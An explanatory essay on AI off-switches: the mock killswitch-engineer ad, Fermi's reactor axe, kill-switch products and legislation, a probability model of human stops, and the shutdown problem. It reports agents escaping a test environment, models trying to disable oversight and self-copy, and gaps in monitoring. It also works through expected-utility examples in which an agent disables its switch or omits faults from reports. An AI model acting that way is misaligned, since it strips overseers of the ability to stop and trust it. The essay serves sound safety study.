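# The Human Off-Switch for AI: From the Joke Job of "Killswitch Engineer" to Serious Proposals for Halting a System

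## The joke job and what a human off-switch has to do

An off-switch for an AI system is any way for people to halt it, such as entering a command in a control panel, cancelling a password or pulling a cable. Interest in off-switches has grown as companies build AI systems that act for hours without supervision, and as some researchers have come to fear that such a system could do serious harm before anyone corrected it. People with this fear see the off-switch as a safeguard for when every other safety measure has failed. Whether that safeguard is sound depends on what a person would have to do to use it. The best-known description of that work is the joke job of "killswitch engineer".

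### The advertisement

In 2023 a mock job advertisement for a "Killswitch Engineer" at OpenAI spread across social media. It offered $300,000 to $500,000 a year for a post in San Francisco, standing beside the servers all day, ready to "unplug them if this thing turns on us". The engineer would be taught "the code word", which colleagues would shout if GPT, OpenAI's model, "goes off the deep end and starts overthrowing countries". Applicants had to be patient, know how to unplug things and be excited about OpenAI's approach to research. They would get bonus points if they could throw a bucket of water on the servers.

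Some people took the advertisement for a real vacancy. Dataconomy, a technology news site, wrote that OpenAI had posted the job in March 2023 with GPT-5, its future model, in mind, and described the argument that followed on Twitter and Reddit. It also listed duties that are not in the advertisement, such as being ready to act "within milliseconds", which is faster than any person can react. IFX Investment's *Symbol of era*, a page on a broker's website, also treats the job as real. The Economist's *Job apocalypse?* (2025) correctly calls the text a "mock job advertisement". Kanaries' *Killswitch Engineer*, a post on a software vendor's blog, says the job never appeared on OpenAI's careers page and that the confusion arose because people shared the screenshot without the joke's context. It also says the joke spread in mid-2023, rather than March. None of these accounts names an author or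 a first post, so the joke's origin remains unknown.

Also in March 2023, ABC News asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the company had a "kill switch". *Can ChatGPT, GPT-4 be shut down with one switch?* (D'Cruze, 2023) reported that he said yes and explained that any engineer could decide to disable the model or replace it with a new version. He thought a model that got past its engineers belonged in a science-fiction film, because the real one was "sitting on a server" until somebody gave it input.

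OpenAI has since advertised a real safety job that pays more than the joke one. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 the company was looking for a "head of preparedness", at $555,000 a year plus equity, to reduce harms in areas such as cybersecurity and users' mental health. That is an executive role, and the nearest counterpart to the person by the plug is the on-call responder. According to OpenAI, the responder must pause a suspect activity unless the responders can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

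The joke is funny because the job sounds easy, and it sounds easy because the advertisement takes a good deal for granted. Somebody will recognise the moment when the model turns. Somebody will settle at once that the moment has come to shout. One person will be near enough and fast enough to act, there will be one plug, and pulling it will end the matter. Put soberly, a human stop requires four steps:

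1. Notice the danger. A person, or an instrument that a person watches, has to pick out the dangerous activity from a great deal of ordinary work.
2. Decide to stop. Someone with the authority to give the order has to give it, knowing that the alarm may be false and that stopping has a cost.
3. Halt the system. The order has to take effect on the machines before the harm happens.
4. Reach every copy and effect of it. Whatever the system has already set going elsewhere has to stop as well.

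In the advertisement, an unnamed "we" notices and decides, the engineer only halts the system, and nobody is assigned the fourth step. The stop fails if any one of the four steps fails. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the rest, the whole would succeed only about two times in three. Independence is probably a generous assumption, since people who notice late have less time for everything that follows.

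### The axe in Chicago

People have stood guard over a dangerous machine with orders to stop it by hand. On 2 December 1942, a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite blocks and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which split other atoms. The reaction sustains itself once each generation of neutrons is as large as the one before. Cadmium rods held the reaction down by absorbing neutrons, and the team pulled them out in stages.

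Argonne's *Piglet and the Pumpkin Field*, a history from the national laboratory that succeeded the wartime project, lists several ways the team could put the cadmium back. A weighted safety rod would drop automatically if the neutron intensity rose too high. Walter Zinn could release an emergency rod by hand. Norman Hilberry stood ready to cut a rope with an axe, and a three-man "suicide squad" waited to douse the pile. Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test* differs in some details. In that account, a rope from the balcony held back a single emergency rod, and Hilberry was to cut the rope if the automatic rods failed.

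According to a popular story that Argonne's history repeats, the word "scram", the nuclear industry's term for a sudden reactor shutdown, began as Fermi's name for Hilberry, an acronym of "safety control rod axe man". Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, doubts this in NRC's *Putting the Axe to the 'Scram' Myth*. Hilberry heard the story only second-hand, years later, and other members of the team credited the word to Volney Wilson, who designed the shutdown circuit. Argonne's *Fermi facts, fables* (2002) records the version Wilson gave at a symposium. In his account, an electrician had just wired the red emergency button and asked how to label it. A colleague asked what one does after pushing it, and Wilson said, "You scram out of here as fast as you can."

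Warren Nyer, a member of the suicide squad, told Wellock much the same and called the axe-man story "a bunch of baloney". The legend has kept growing, though. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Reactor veteran recalls account of the birth of a key word* (2000), the axeman is a professional logger whom the Army rushed in from the Pacific Northwest, a version Wellock calls fanciful. The axe is better supported than the acronym, because Hilberry himself recalled standing there with it and feeling "silly as hell".

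He felt silly because everyone present trusted the science, with good reason. Suppose that a source adds S neutrons in each generation and that each neutron produces, on average, k neutrons in the next. While k is below 1, the population settles at S + Sk + Sk² + …, which equals S/(1 − k). As k approaches 1, the point where the reaction becomes self-sustaining, that number grows without limit and its inverse, (1 − k)/S, falls to zero. Fermi's team could therefore count neutrons as the pile grew, plot the inverse, and predict the size at which it would reach zero. Robert Christy, a colleague, recalled at the symposium that on the day, Fermi compared the pile's behavior with his prediction each time the rods moved, and let it approach the critical point only when he was fully satisfied.

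An axe suited the pile for several reasons. The whole pile stood in one room, so a rod that stopped the reaction there stopped it completely. Fermi already knew the proper value of the quantity the team measured for signs of danger. The emergency rod fell by gravity and needed no power. Neutrons also behave the same way whether or not Hilberry is standing by with an axe, so a rod that worked in a rehearsal would work in an emergency. Little of this carries over to AI. An AI system may run in many places at once. Nobody can calculate its behavior beforehand the way Fermi could calculate the pile's, and its output depends on what it reads, which may include a description of its own off-switch.

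Hilberry was also one of several safeguards, coming after an automatic rod and before the suicide squad, whereas the killswitch engineer works alone. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026 after more than three years there, sees a similar lack of backups in the real AI industry. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argued that AI laboratories should learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, and that they now work with "far less redundancy and rigor" than those fields do.

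### What there is to switch off

The operator of an AI system would be stopping a trained program, called a model. The model consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. To run the model, a company loads copies of the weights onto specialised chips in a data centre, where each running copy takes in text and produces text in response. ChatGPT is a hosted model, meaning that it runs on the company's machines and users send it requests over the internet.

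A model by itself only produces output. It becomes an agent when somebody connects it to tools, so that it can take actions over many steps. The software that connects them is called the harness. It sends the model a task and a list of tools, reads the reply, carries out the action specified in the reply (such as running a command or opening a web page), sends back the result, and repeats the process. Altman's remark about a model that waits for input fairly described ChatGPT in March 2023. In an agent, the harness supplies the next input, so the agent can run for hours without anyone typing anything.

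The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and can order it to stop. A hosted agent often has two operators, the company that hosts the model and the business that runs the harness, and each can stop things the other cannot. A system has a human in the loop when a person must approve an action before it happens or can stop it while it is under way. A programmer who sets a coding agent to ask before it runs each command has the power to approve actions, while the killswitch engineer could only interrupt them.

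The narrowest meaning of "switching off" such a system is ending one task. OpenAI announced a tool for this, Control Room, on 9 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds*. Every research job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier, which it attaches to each request for model output. The inference engine (the model as it runs on the chips) checks with Control Room before it answers. To stop a job, a person or a monitoring system marks its identifier as stopped in Control Room, and the engine refuses the job's next request.

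According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), the job's own code keeps running. It can still request output but will get none. The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the engines cache recent permissions to reduce traffic to Control Room. If Control Room breaks down, model output stops, just as a rod falls when its rope breaks. OpenAI has installed the system across its research infrastructure, where it sees the greatest need, so the 35-second limit applies to the company's internal jobs, not to customers' agents.

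An operator can also leave the model running and take away what the agent needs to act, mainly its credentials, the keys and passwords that let it into other systems. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, has built a product called "Agent Kill Switch" that does this. It can halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and it then blocks the credentials, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). MuleSoft claims that the halt order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no test of that claim.

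A more drastic measure is to withdraw the model from all customers at once. Engineers can remove that version from the routing layer, the software that directs requests to the running copies, so that no new requests reach them. Alternatively, they can replace it with an earlier version, which is close to what Altman described in 2023. Either method affects only the copies that the host itself runs.

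Another idea is to pull the plug. President Trump seemed to have something like this in mind when he said of robots, "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Companies can turn off individual servers, but a powerful system runs across many computers. "There's no single plug to pull," Axios wrote. Some people therefore want to build the switch into the hardware. Williams reported for TechRadar that OpenAI's hardware chief wants this for the company's own machines. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with a valid authorisation, so that withholding it would cut off the computing power. The think tank acknowledged that engineers would first have to harden existing versions of the technology against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

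Cutting the power stops the computation but leaves the weights in storage, so the operator can start the model again. The milder measures also only pause the model unless somebody deletes the weights. The bucket of water is the one item in the advertisement likely to do lasting damage, but it would ruin only the servers it hit.

The broader the stop, the more harm a mistake does. According to Kanaries, a false alarm at the level of a single tool adds an approval step, while one that triggers a full shutdown causes an outage. An operator who can end one job and lose only one experiment can therefore act on a doubtful alarm, but an operator whose only switch cuts off every customer will want to be surer first, which takes time.

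## The case for a last-resort off-switch and the case against relying on one

Supporters of an off-switch point out that however capable an AI system becomes, it runs on chips that need electricity, and some person or company controls those chips. People therefore have a way to stop it that does not depend on its good behaviour. Most critics accept this but doubt that anyone should count on the switch when it is needed, and some think that counting on it would make matters worse.

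### Somebody controls the power

Nicolas Papernot, a computer-security specialist at the University of Toronto, told the news agency AFP in September 2026 that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by denying it the computing power it needs to run. NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, which carries the AFP report, also cites Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales. Abbass considers an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible" for a centralised system that its operator fully controls. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, told USA Today that a shutdown at the level of a building or data centre "could be trivially easy", a matter of pulling a plug, cutting the power or blocking internet access.

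These claims all concern a system that runs only where its operator put it. Papernot added that if an AI had spread a computer worm, people would have to stop every copy, device by device. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a system already spread around the world, and examines options including a global internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. "Trivially easy" therefore describes the third of the four steps, halting the system, on machines the operator can reach.

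In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive because it judged the guardrails on Anthropic's two most powerful models too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Both models went offline as a result. The episode shows that a company can withdraw its hosted models when a government insists. It is weaker evidence that people could shut down a system that has gone wrong, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that either model did anything to prevent the withdrawal.

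Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, told the BBC in September 2026 that most AI laboratories have ways to shut down their systems. Outsiders have only the companies' word for this, so a law requiring an off-switch may still be useful. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s Jack Clark* (2026), Clark asked whether companies should have to maintain a kill switch and whether a third party could verify it. He did not back any particular law, saying that society "might want to eventually pass rules around" the matter.

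Two members of the US House of Representatives, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, had already proposed such a rule in the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, argued in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that no law currently guarantees that companies can stop a system that escapes human control.

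This case for a backstop holds even if the switch is unreliable. If a switch works in one out of three dangerous incidents that get past the training, testing and access controls, it prevents a third of the disasters that would otherwise follow. Where the possible harm is very large, that is worth a good deal of money and inconvenience. The argument holds only if having the switch does not weaken the earlier safeguards or increase the number of incidents.

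### Emergency stops on ordinary machines

Supporters also point to precedent. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) writes that society routinely fits kill switches to powerful machines, including manufacturing plants, subways, power grids and jet skis. He compares a shutdown order to a recall of contaminated food or defective cars, and sees no reason why AI should be the one machine people cannot turn off.

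European machine-safety law supports his main point. The EU's Machinery Regulation (available on EUR-Lex) replaces the existing directive in January 2027, according to the equipment maker ABB. It requires most machinery to have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. Once someone gives the stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping, and releasing the stop device must not restart it. If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour", people must also be able to correct it at all times. These rules don't cover a chatbot in a data centre, but they show what engineers expect of a stop control.

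They also require emergency stops to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". A machine needs no emergency stop if one would not lessen the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. Where several machines work together, the stop must also halt any related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. Anyone who uses factory machinery as a precedent for an AI off-switch has to accept these provisions too. Lieu accepts the first, at least in spirit, since he calls a shutdown a "last resort" and wants the government to try lesser restrictions before it.

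His jet ski is an awkward example because a human off-switch for AI depends on someone noticing a danger and deciding to act, while the jet ski's switch requires neither. The rider wears a cord clipped to the engine switch, and falling off pulls the cord out and stops the engine. Expiring credentials are a closer equivalent for AI agents, and Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. An agent whose passwords last an hour loses its access after an hour unless somebody renews them. This limits how long an unnoticed problem can last, but an hour may be enough for serious harm, and the method fails if people renew the passwords out of habit or software renews them automatically.

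Lieu also draws a comparison with brakes, which he says let cars go fast. But drivers use their brakes on every journey and soon notice wear, whereas an operator may go years without a full emergency shutdown, so a fault in the procedure could stay hidden until someone needs it. Regular rehearsals would help reveal such faults, and so might Clark's idea of outside verification.

### A misleading picture

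Thierry Poibeau, an AI expert at the French National Centre for Scientific Research, told AFP that the image of a single button for switching off AI is misleading because nobody controls AI as a whole. Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible" at present and likened it to shutting down the internet globally. These objections don't apply to Lieu and Moran's bill, which would require each large developer to be able to stop its own systems. Lieu concedes in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill would not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

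The switch metaphor does more harm by hiding the work of noticing a problem and deciding to stop the system. That work may involve a monitoring program, an employee who reads the alert, a manager who can authorise a stop and a customer whose business will suffer. Each can delay or prevent the stop, even if engineers improve the switch itself.

The term "kill switch" is also loose enough to mislead. USA Today describes it as a catch-all for any guardrail that could prevent or disrupt an agent's unwanted actions, including attempts to interpret a model's workings well enough to predict bad behaviour. A company could truthfully claim to have a kill switch and mean a power cable, an approval prompt or a research programme. Third-party verification would be worth little until someone specified which of these to verify.

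Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a professor of computer science at Sorbonne University, warns in NDTV's report that the debate can encourage the misleading idea that the greatest risk from AI is that it will develop a will of its own. He thinks people's growing dependence on such systems is the more concrete risk.

Lieu's argument does not depend on his rhetoric, some of which deserves this criticism. He calls advanced models "relentless" and writes that they will "stop at nothing". His main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lieu says there was no malice in it. An agent pursuing a badly specified task can do harm without malice, and people need to be able to interrupt it, just as they need an emergency stop on a factory press.

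Ganascia's point about dependence is harder for supporters to dismiss because it concerns the switch itself. Papernot thinks operators can cut off computing power, but also expects this to become harder as businesses and institutions come to rely on AI for legitimate work that the cutoff would also stop.

### False assurance

The objection with the most evidence comes from research on an older problem, governments' use of algorithms. Ben Green, who studies these algorithms, co-wrote a Slate article warning policymakers and companies against presenting human involvement, even "meaningful" involvement, as an antidote to the harm algorithms do, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021). In 2022, Green extended the argument by surveying 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He found that the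 evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also found that the policies make matters worse by lending legitimacy to faulty tools, because an agency can point to the human overseer instead of fixing the tool.

Green wrote about people who oversee an algorithm's decisions, so his findings apply only partly to people who cut a system's power. They apply to noticing a problem and deciding whether to shut the system down, since both require a person to judge a machine's work, but not to whether a server stops when somebody unplugs it.

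His point about legitimacy also applies here if companies release systems that they would have held back without a switch. Some supporters of the bill present this as an advantage. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, says in the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that companies able to stop their agents will release products sooner, enter "higher-stakes markets" and take business from rivals who lack that ability. He may be right, but if so, the switch will change how much risk companies take, and the backstop argument assumed that it would not.

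Supporters can fairly answer that Green's case counts against untested oversight. An outside tester could order a shutdown without warning and time it, but this would mostly check the halting step. The tester would also have to stage realistic dangerous behaviour to check whether the company notices it, and hide from staff that it is a drill to check whether they decide to shut the system down. Both are possible, but a certificate that a company's kill switch works could easily be based on the halting step because it is the simplest to test.

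### A switch that attackers can use

Attackers can also target a shutdown mechanism, either disabling it so that a dangerous system keeps running or triggering it so that a useful system stops.

The first worry applies to the AI system itself as well as to human intruders. IT Brew raises the possibility that agents able to break out of a test environment to complete a task might also be able to turn off a kill switch. The controls around today's models do have weaknesses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Axios. Anthropic has since patched some of them.

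An intruder with the right login to a product like MuleSoft's could halt a company's entire account. Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that AI can help defend against cyberattacks and that a kill switch could take away this benefit. An attacker might therefore trigger the switch first to disable those defenses.

Designers cannot fully protect an off-switch against both an agent trying to disable it and an intruder trying to trigger it. OpenAI's Control Room cuts off model output when Control Room itself fails, so an agent gains nothing by crashing it, but an intruder who wants to stop the company's research need only crash it. If the models kept running after a failure, the intruder's attack would no longer work, but an agent could escape control by causing a crash. Supporters can reasonably prefer to cut off output, because an outage is usually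 temporary and a catastrophe may be permanent. That preference becomes harder to defend once hospitals or power companies depend on the system.

None of this is unique to AI, since the Machinery Regulation already requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. AI adds the possibility that the machine under control is among the attackers.

### Multiplying the four steps

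Some arithmetic shows how much the human steps matter. The probabilities here are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them for a real system. Suppose that in a dangerous incident:

- someone notices in time with probability 0.5;
- if someone notices, a person with authority decides to stop with probability 0.8;
- if that person gives the order, the system halts in time with probability 0.95;
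- if the system halts, the stop reaches every copy and effect with probability 0.9.

The whole stop then works with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.342, or about 34% of the time, even though three of the four steps have a probability of at least 0.8. The table shows the effect of improving different steps.

| Case | Notice | Decide | Halt | Reach | Whole stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 34% |
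| Perfect halting | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 36% |
| Better noticing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 62% |
| Better noticing and deciding | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 73% |

A flawless halting mechanism, which is what most people picture when they hear "kill switch", adds less than two percentage points to the overall success rate, while better detection of incidents adds 27. The overall rate cannot exceed that of the weakest step, so while people notice only half of the incidents, perfecting every other step would raise it only to 50%.

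In general, if the whole stop works with probability P and one step works with probability p, a small improvement d in that step raises P by d × P/p, so the gain is largest where p is smallest. With the starting values, raising the chance of noticing by one percentage point adds about 0.68 of a point to the total, while the same increase in the chance of halting adds 0.36. On these figures, a company should spend on monitoring before it buys a better off-switch.

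### When one system undermines several steps

The 34% is too hopeful for the incidents people fear most. Multiplying the probabilities is sound if each one assumes the earlier steps succeeded. But an operator would get most of these probabilities from drills and everyday faults, probably one step at a time, when nothing is working against the stop.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single event disables several safeguards that were supposed to be separate, as when a flood ruins both a pump and its spare. A capable AI system could cause this kind of failure. It might keep its activity out of the records that people read, give the employee on call an innocent explanation, change the permissions the stop order relies on, and start copies of itself elsewhere. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) says in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's announcement that models in controlled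 tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Those two actions alone would affect the first and last steps of a shutdown.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a system lowers the four probabilities to 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The whole stop then works 3% of the time. The operator might not be able to detect this from its overall record. If one incident in ten involved such a system and the rest were ordinary, the average success rate would be about 31%, which is hard to tell from 34% over a handful of incidents.

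Backups are the usual remedy for a weak step. Two monitors that each miss half of the dangerous incidents would together miss only a quarter if their misses were independent. Results from Anthropic show that misses can overlap heavily. In a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, the company described putting 40 simulated attacks through ten monitoring trials. Axios reports that the monitoring missed the same 20 attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

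The monitor missed 20 of the 40 attacks in all ten trials. If the misses had been random, the same number of detections spread evenly over the attacks would have left at most about three uncaught. An attack that escaped the monitor once tended to escape it again, so running the same monitor more often would have helped very little. These were staged attacks on one company's monitoring, and newer versions may do better, but the result is a warning against treating similar safeguards as independent.

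The supporters' best reply is that designers can choose safeguards that fail for different reasons. Hilberry's axe did not rely on the circuit that dropped the automatic rod, and a breaker that a person opens by hand does not rely on software that an agent could alter. This physical separation protects the halting step well, but it does not help if the operator has seen no reason to open the breaker, or if copies are running in another building.

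These figures also allow a rough estimate for the false-assurance argument of how much extra risk-taking would cancel a switch's benefit. Suppose there are 100 dangerous incidents, each of which ends in disaster unless somebody stops it. A switch that works 34% of the time leaves 66 disasters. If confidence in the switch leads companies to take more risks, incidents would have to rise by about 52%, to 152, before there were 100 disasters again. With a switch that works 3% of the time, a rise of about 3% would be enough. If companies behave as Beall predicts, the switch could still reduce disasters from ordinary faults while increasing those from a capable system that undermines it.

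### Four questions of fact

Someone who accepts all of this arithmetic can still come down on either side, depending on the numbers they put in. Most of the disagreement comes from four questions:

- Do current systems resist being shut down? If they do not, the figures from ordinary drills are a fair guide for now. If they do, one system may already be able to weaken several steps together.
- Can a person notice the danger and decide to stop in time? Green's survey suggests pessimism about human oversight in general, but an emergency stop asks for a cruder judgement than the policies he studied.
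- Does stopping the machine end the danger? Vermeer's "trivially easy" holds for one building, and the value of the switch depends on how often a dangerous system would still be inside it.
- Would the people who hold the switch use it? Vermeer doubts that a company would, if it had to bear the cost of stopping and faced no liability for carrying on.

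## Why a capable system might prevent its own shutdown

Mathematicians were asking whether people could keep control of intelligent machines decades before anyone built a machine that could interfere with its own off-switch. The argument that an intelligent machine would have a reason to resist shutdown came in 2008, and it seems to require only that the machine has a goal. Researchers have since proved theorems that support the argument, but critics say it depends on assumptions its supporters have not yet defended.

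### Turing and Wiener

On 15 May 1951, the British computing pioneer Alan Turing gave the third of five BBC radio talks about the new computers. According to *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004), the series repeatedly reassured listeners that the work was unlikely to lead to "electronic brains", though Turing was something of an exception. In his talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he argued that a computer could in principle imitate a brain, and asked where people would stand if a machine thought better than they did. He allowed that people might keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that humans would still feel greatly humbled as a species.

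Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that people would know when to use an off-switch. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he pointed out that when a machine works faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because his body gives him no sense of its position. If an owner programmed a bottle factory for maximum output, the unsold bottles might bankrupt him before he learned that he should have stopped the factory six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere" had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

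The bottle factory does nothing to prevent its own shutdown. Wiener came closer to describing resistance when he compared machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he argued, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. The comparison is limited because a slave has his own life to protect, while a machine would need some other reason to avoid shutdown.

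### A reason to keep running

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that a machine's task would give it a reason to resist shutdown. His example was a chess-playing robot, a choice he explains in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the version of his conference talk on his website. Another speaker had ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro replied that a chess robot would also resist shutdown unless its designers were very careful, and would try to copy itself onto other machines.

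The robot's goal is to win as many games as possible, and it can't win any without power, so keeping the power on serves that goal better than letting it go off. The argument does not depend on the robot having fear or a survival instinct. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this to friends, although adults at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he described drives as "tendencies which will be acted upon unless something explicitly contradicts them", which leaves room for a designer to supply the contradiction.

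In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so agents with very different goals would converge on them. Staying in operation is one such aim. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the point in 2019: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

The argument can be made exact using expected utility, which is the sum of the values an agent places on each possible outcome, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a task is worth 10 to an agent if the agent finishes it and 0 if somebody interrupts it. The chance of interruption is 20%, and the time and effort of disabling the off-switch reduce the agent's utility by 1. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Disabling it makes success certain and has an expected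 utility of 10 − 1 = 9, so an agent that picks the option with the higher expected utility disables the switch. In general, if the task is worth V and the chance of interruption is q, such an agent disables the switch whenever doing so reduces its utility by less than q × V, which is 2 in this example.

The same calculation shows why people worry about capable systems in particular. If the operator caught and stopped a clumsy agent's tampering 30% of the time, tampering would be worth only 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, and the agent would do better to comply. A more skilled agent could tamper with less effort and would be harder to catch.

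### Quieter routes

An AI system can avoid shutdown without tampering with its off-switch. *Human Control* (2023) models shutdown as a sequence of events. The system first makes a decision that affects whether a human orders a shutdown. It then decides whether to obey, and that choice affects whether it and any agents it has created actually shut down. A system could therefore obey every order it received and still avoid shutdown, by acting early to keep a human from ordering one.

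In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) describes several ways an agent could prevent its own shutdown. It could hide behaviour that people would dislike, or talk them out of a shutdown with misleading arguments, promises or threats. It could also set up a decoy button or create versions of itself that ignore the real one. Together, these methods could defeat all four steps of a human stop.

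In the numerical example, hiding a fault can serve the agent better than sabotage. Suppose that leaving the fault out of its progress report carries a penalty of 0.1 but cuts the chance of interruption from 20% to 5%.

| Action | Chance of finishing | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 80% | 0 | 8 |
| Disable the switch | 100% | 1 | 9 |
| Disable it clumsily | 70% | 1 | 6 |
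| Omit the fault from the report | 95% | 0.1 | 9.4 |

The omission is also harder to recognise as resistance, since a reader might take it for ordinary brevity.

### The shutdown problem

Nate Soares and colleagues turned this worry into a design problem in 2015. They wanted to build an agent with corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out their four conditions. The agent should:

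- tolerate or help with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, that break;
- preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

Thornley works with a narrower version, which has become a standard statement of the shutdown problem. The agent must shut down when somebody presses its shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause the button press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. The problem would be simple without the competence requirement, because an agent that does nothing is easy to switch off. But developers might reject such an agent and build useful ones that resist shutdown.

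The ban on causing a shutdown is meant for agents that would seek one. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, describe an agent whose reward is negative everywhere except in the shutdown state, where it is zero. That agent goes straight to the shutdown state and does no useful work. A worse agent might misbehave until somebody shut it down.

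A designer could produce such an agent by accident. Suppose that, to stop the agent in the example from disabling its switch, a designer makes shutting down on request worth 12, more than the 10 for finishing. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4, which is more than disabling it is worth. But provoking the operator into a shutdown is worth even more, 12 − 1 = 11, because interfering subtracts only 1. To keep the agent from interfering either way, the designer would have to set the value of an ordered shutdown between 5 and 11.25. If interfering subtracted only 0.1, the safe range would shrink to between 9.5 and about 10.1. A more capable agent can interfere more easily, so it leaves the designer less room for error.

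### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley proved that the difficulty also applies to some agents that do not maximise expected utility. His word "prefers" can simply describe how an agent acts, as when a chess program acts as if it valued rooks above knights.

His First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where each choice changes only the probability of a press. If the agent prefers the button to stay unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it prefers the button pressed, it will reliably try to cause one. The theorem holds for any agent that meets six conditions:

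- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is on offer.
- It predicts what it would do or get at the next step, and chooses with that in mind.
- It does not mind tampering with the button as such.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it does not care how probability is divided between them.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
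- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it prefers.

An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but the Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely be neutral about it. The theorem adds completeness to the earlier conditions that preferences do not depend on the other options and that they chain together consistently. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. If it is indifferent, it will prefer a third option to both as long as that option is even slightly better than one of them.

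Thornley's example is an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run, which ends early because somebody presses the shutdown button, or a long run. Between runs of the same length, the agent always prefers the one with more facts. For each short run, there is at most one long run that the agent neither prefers to it nor ranks below it. The agent therefore lacks a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. In the other pairs, of which there are at least 30, it prefers one run to the other, which gives it a possible reason to prevent or cause a press.

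The Third Theorem shows that an agent willing to give up something now for more later will, in some cases, also accept a loss now to prevent or cause a later shutdown. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. This result requires the agent to have complete and consistent preferences that depend only on how much it achieves at each step and when it is shut down. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and an extra step with no discoveries is worth nothing to it. Rather than find 50 facts and then shut down, it would spend the whole first step keeping the button unpressed, finding no facts, so that it could find 101 at the second.

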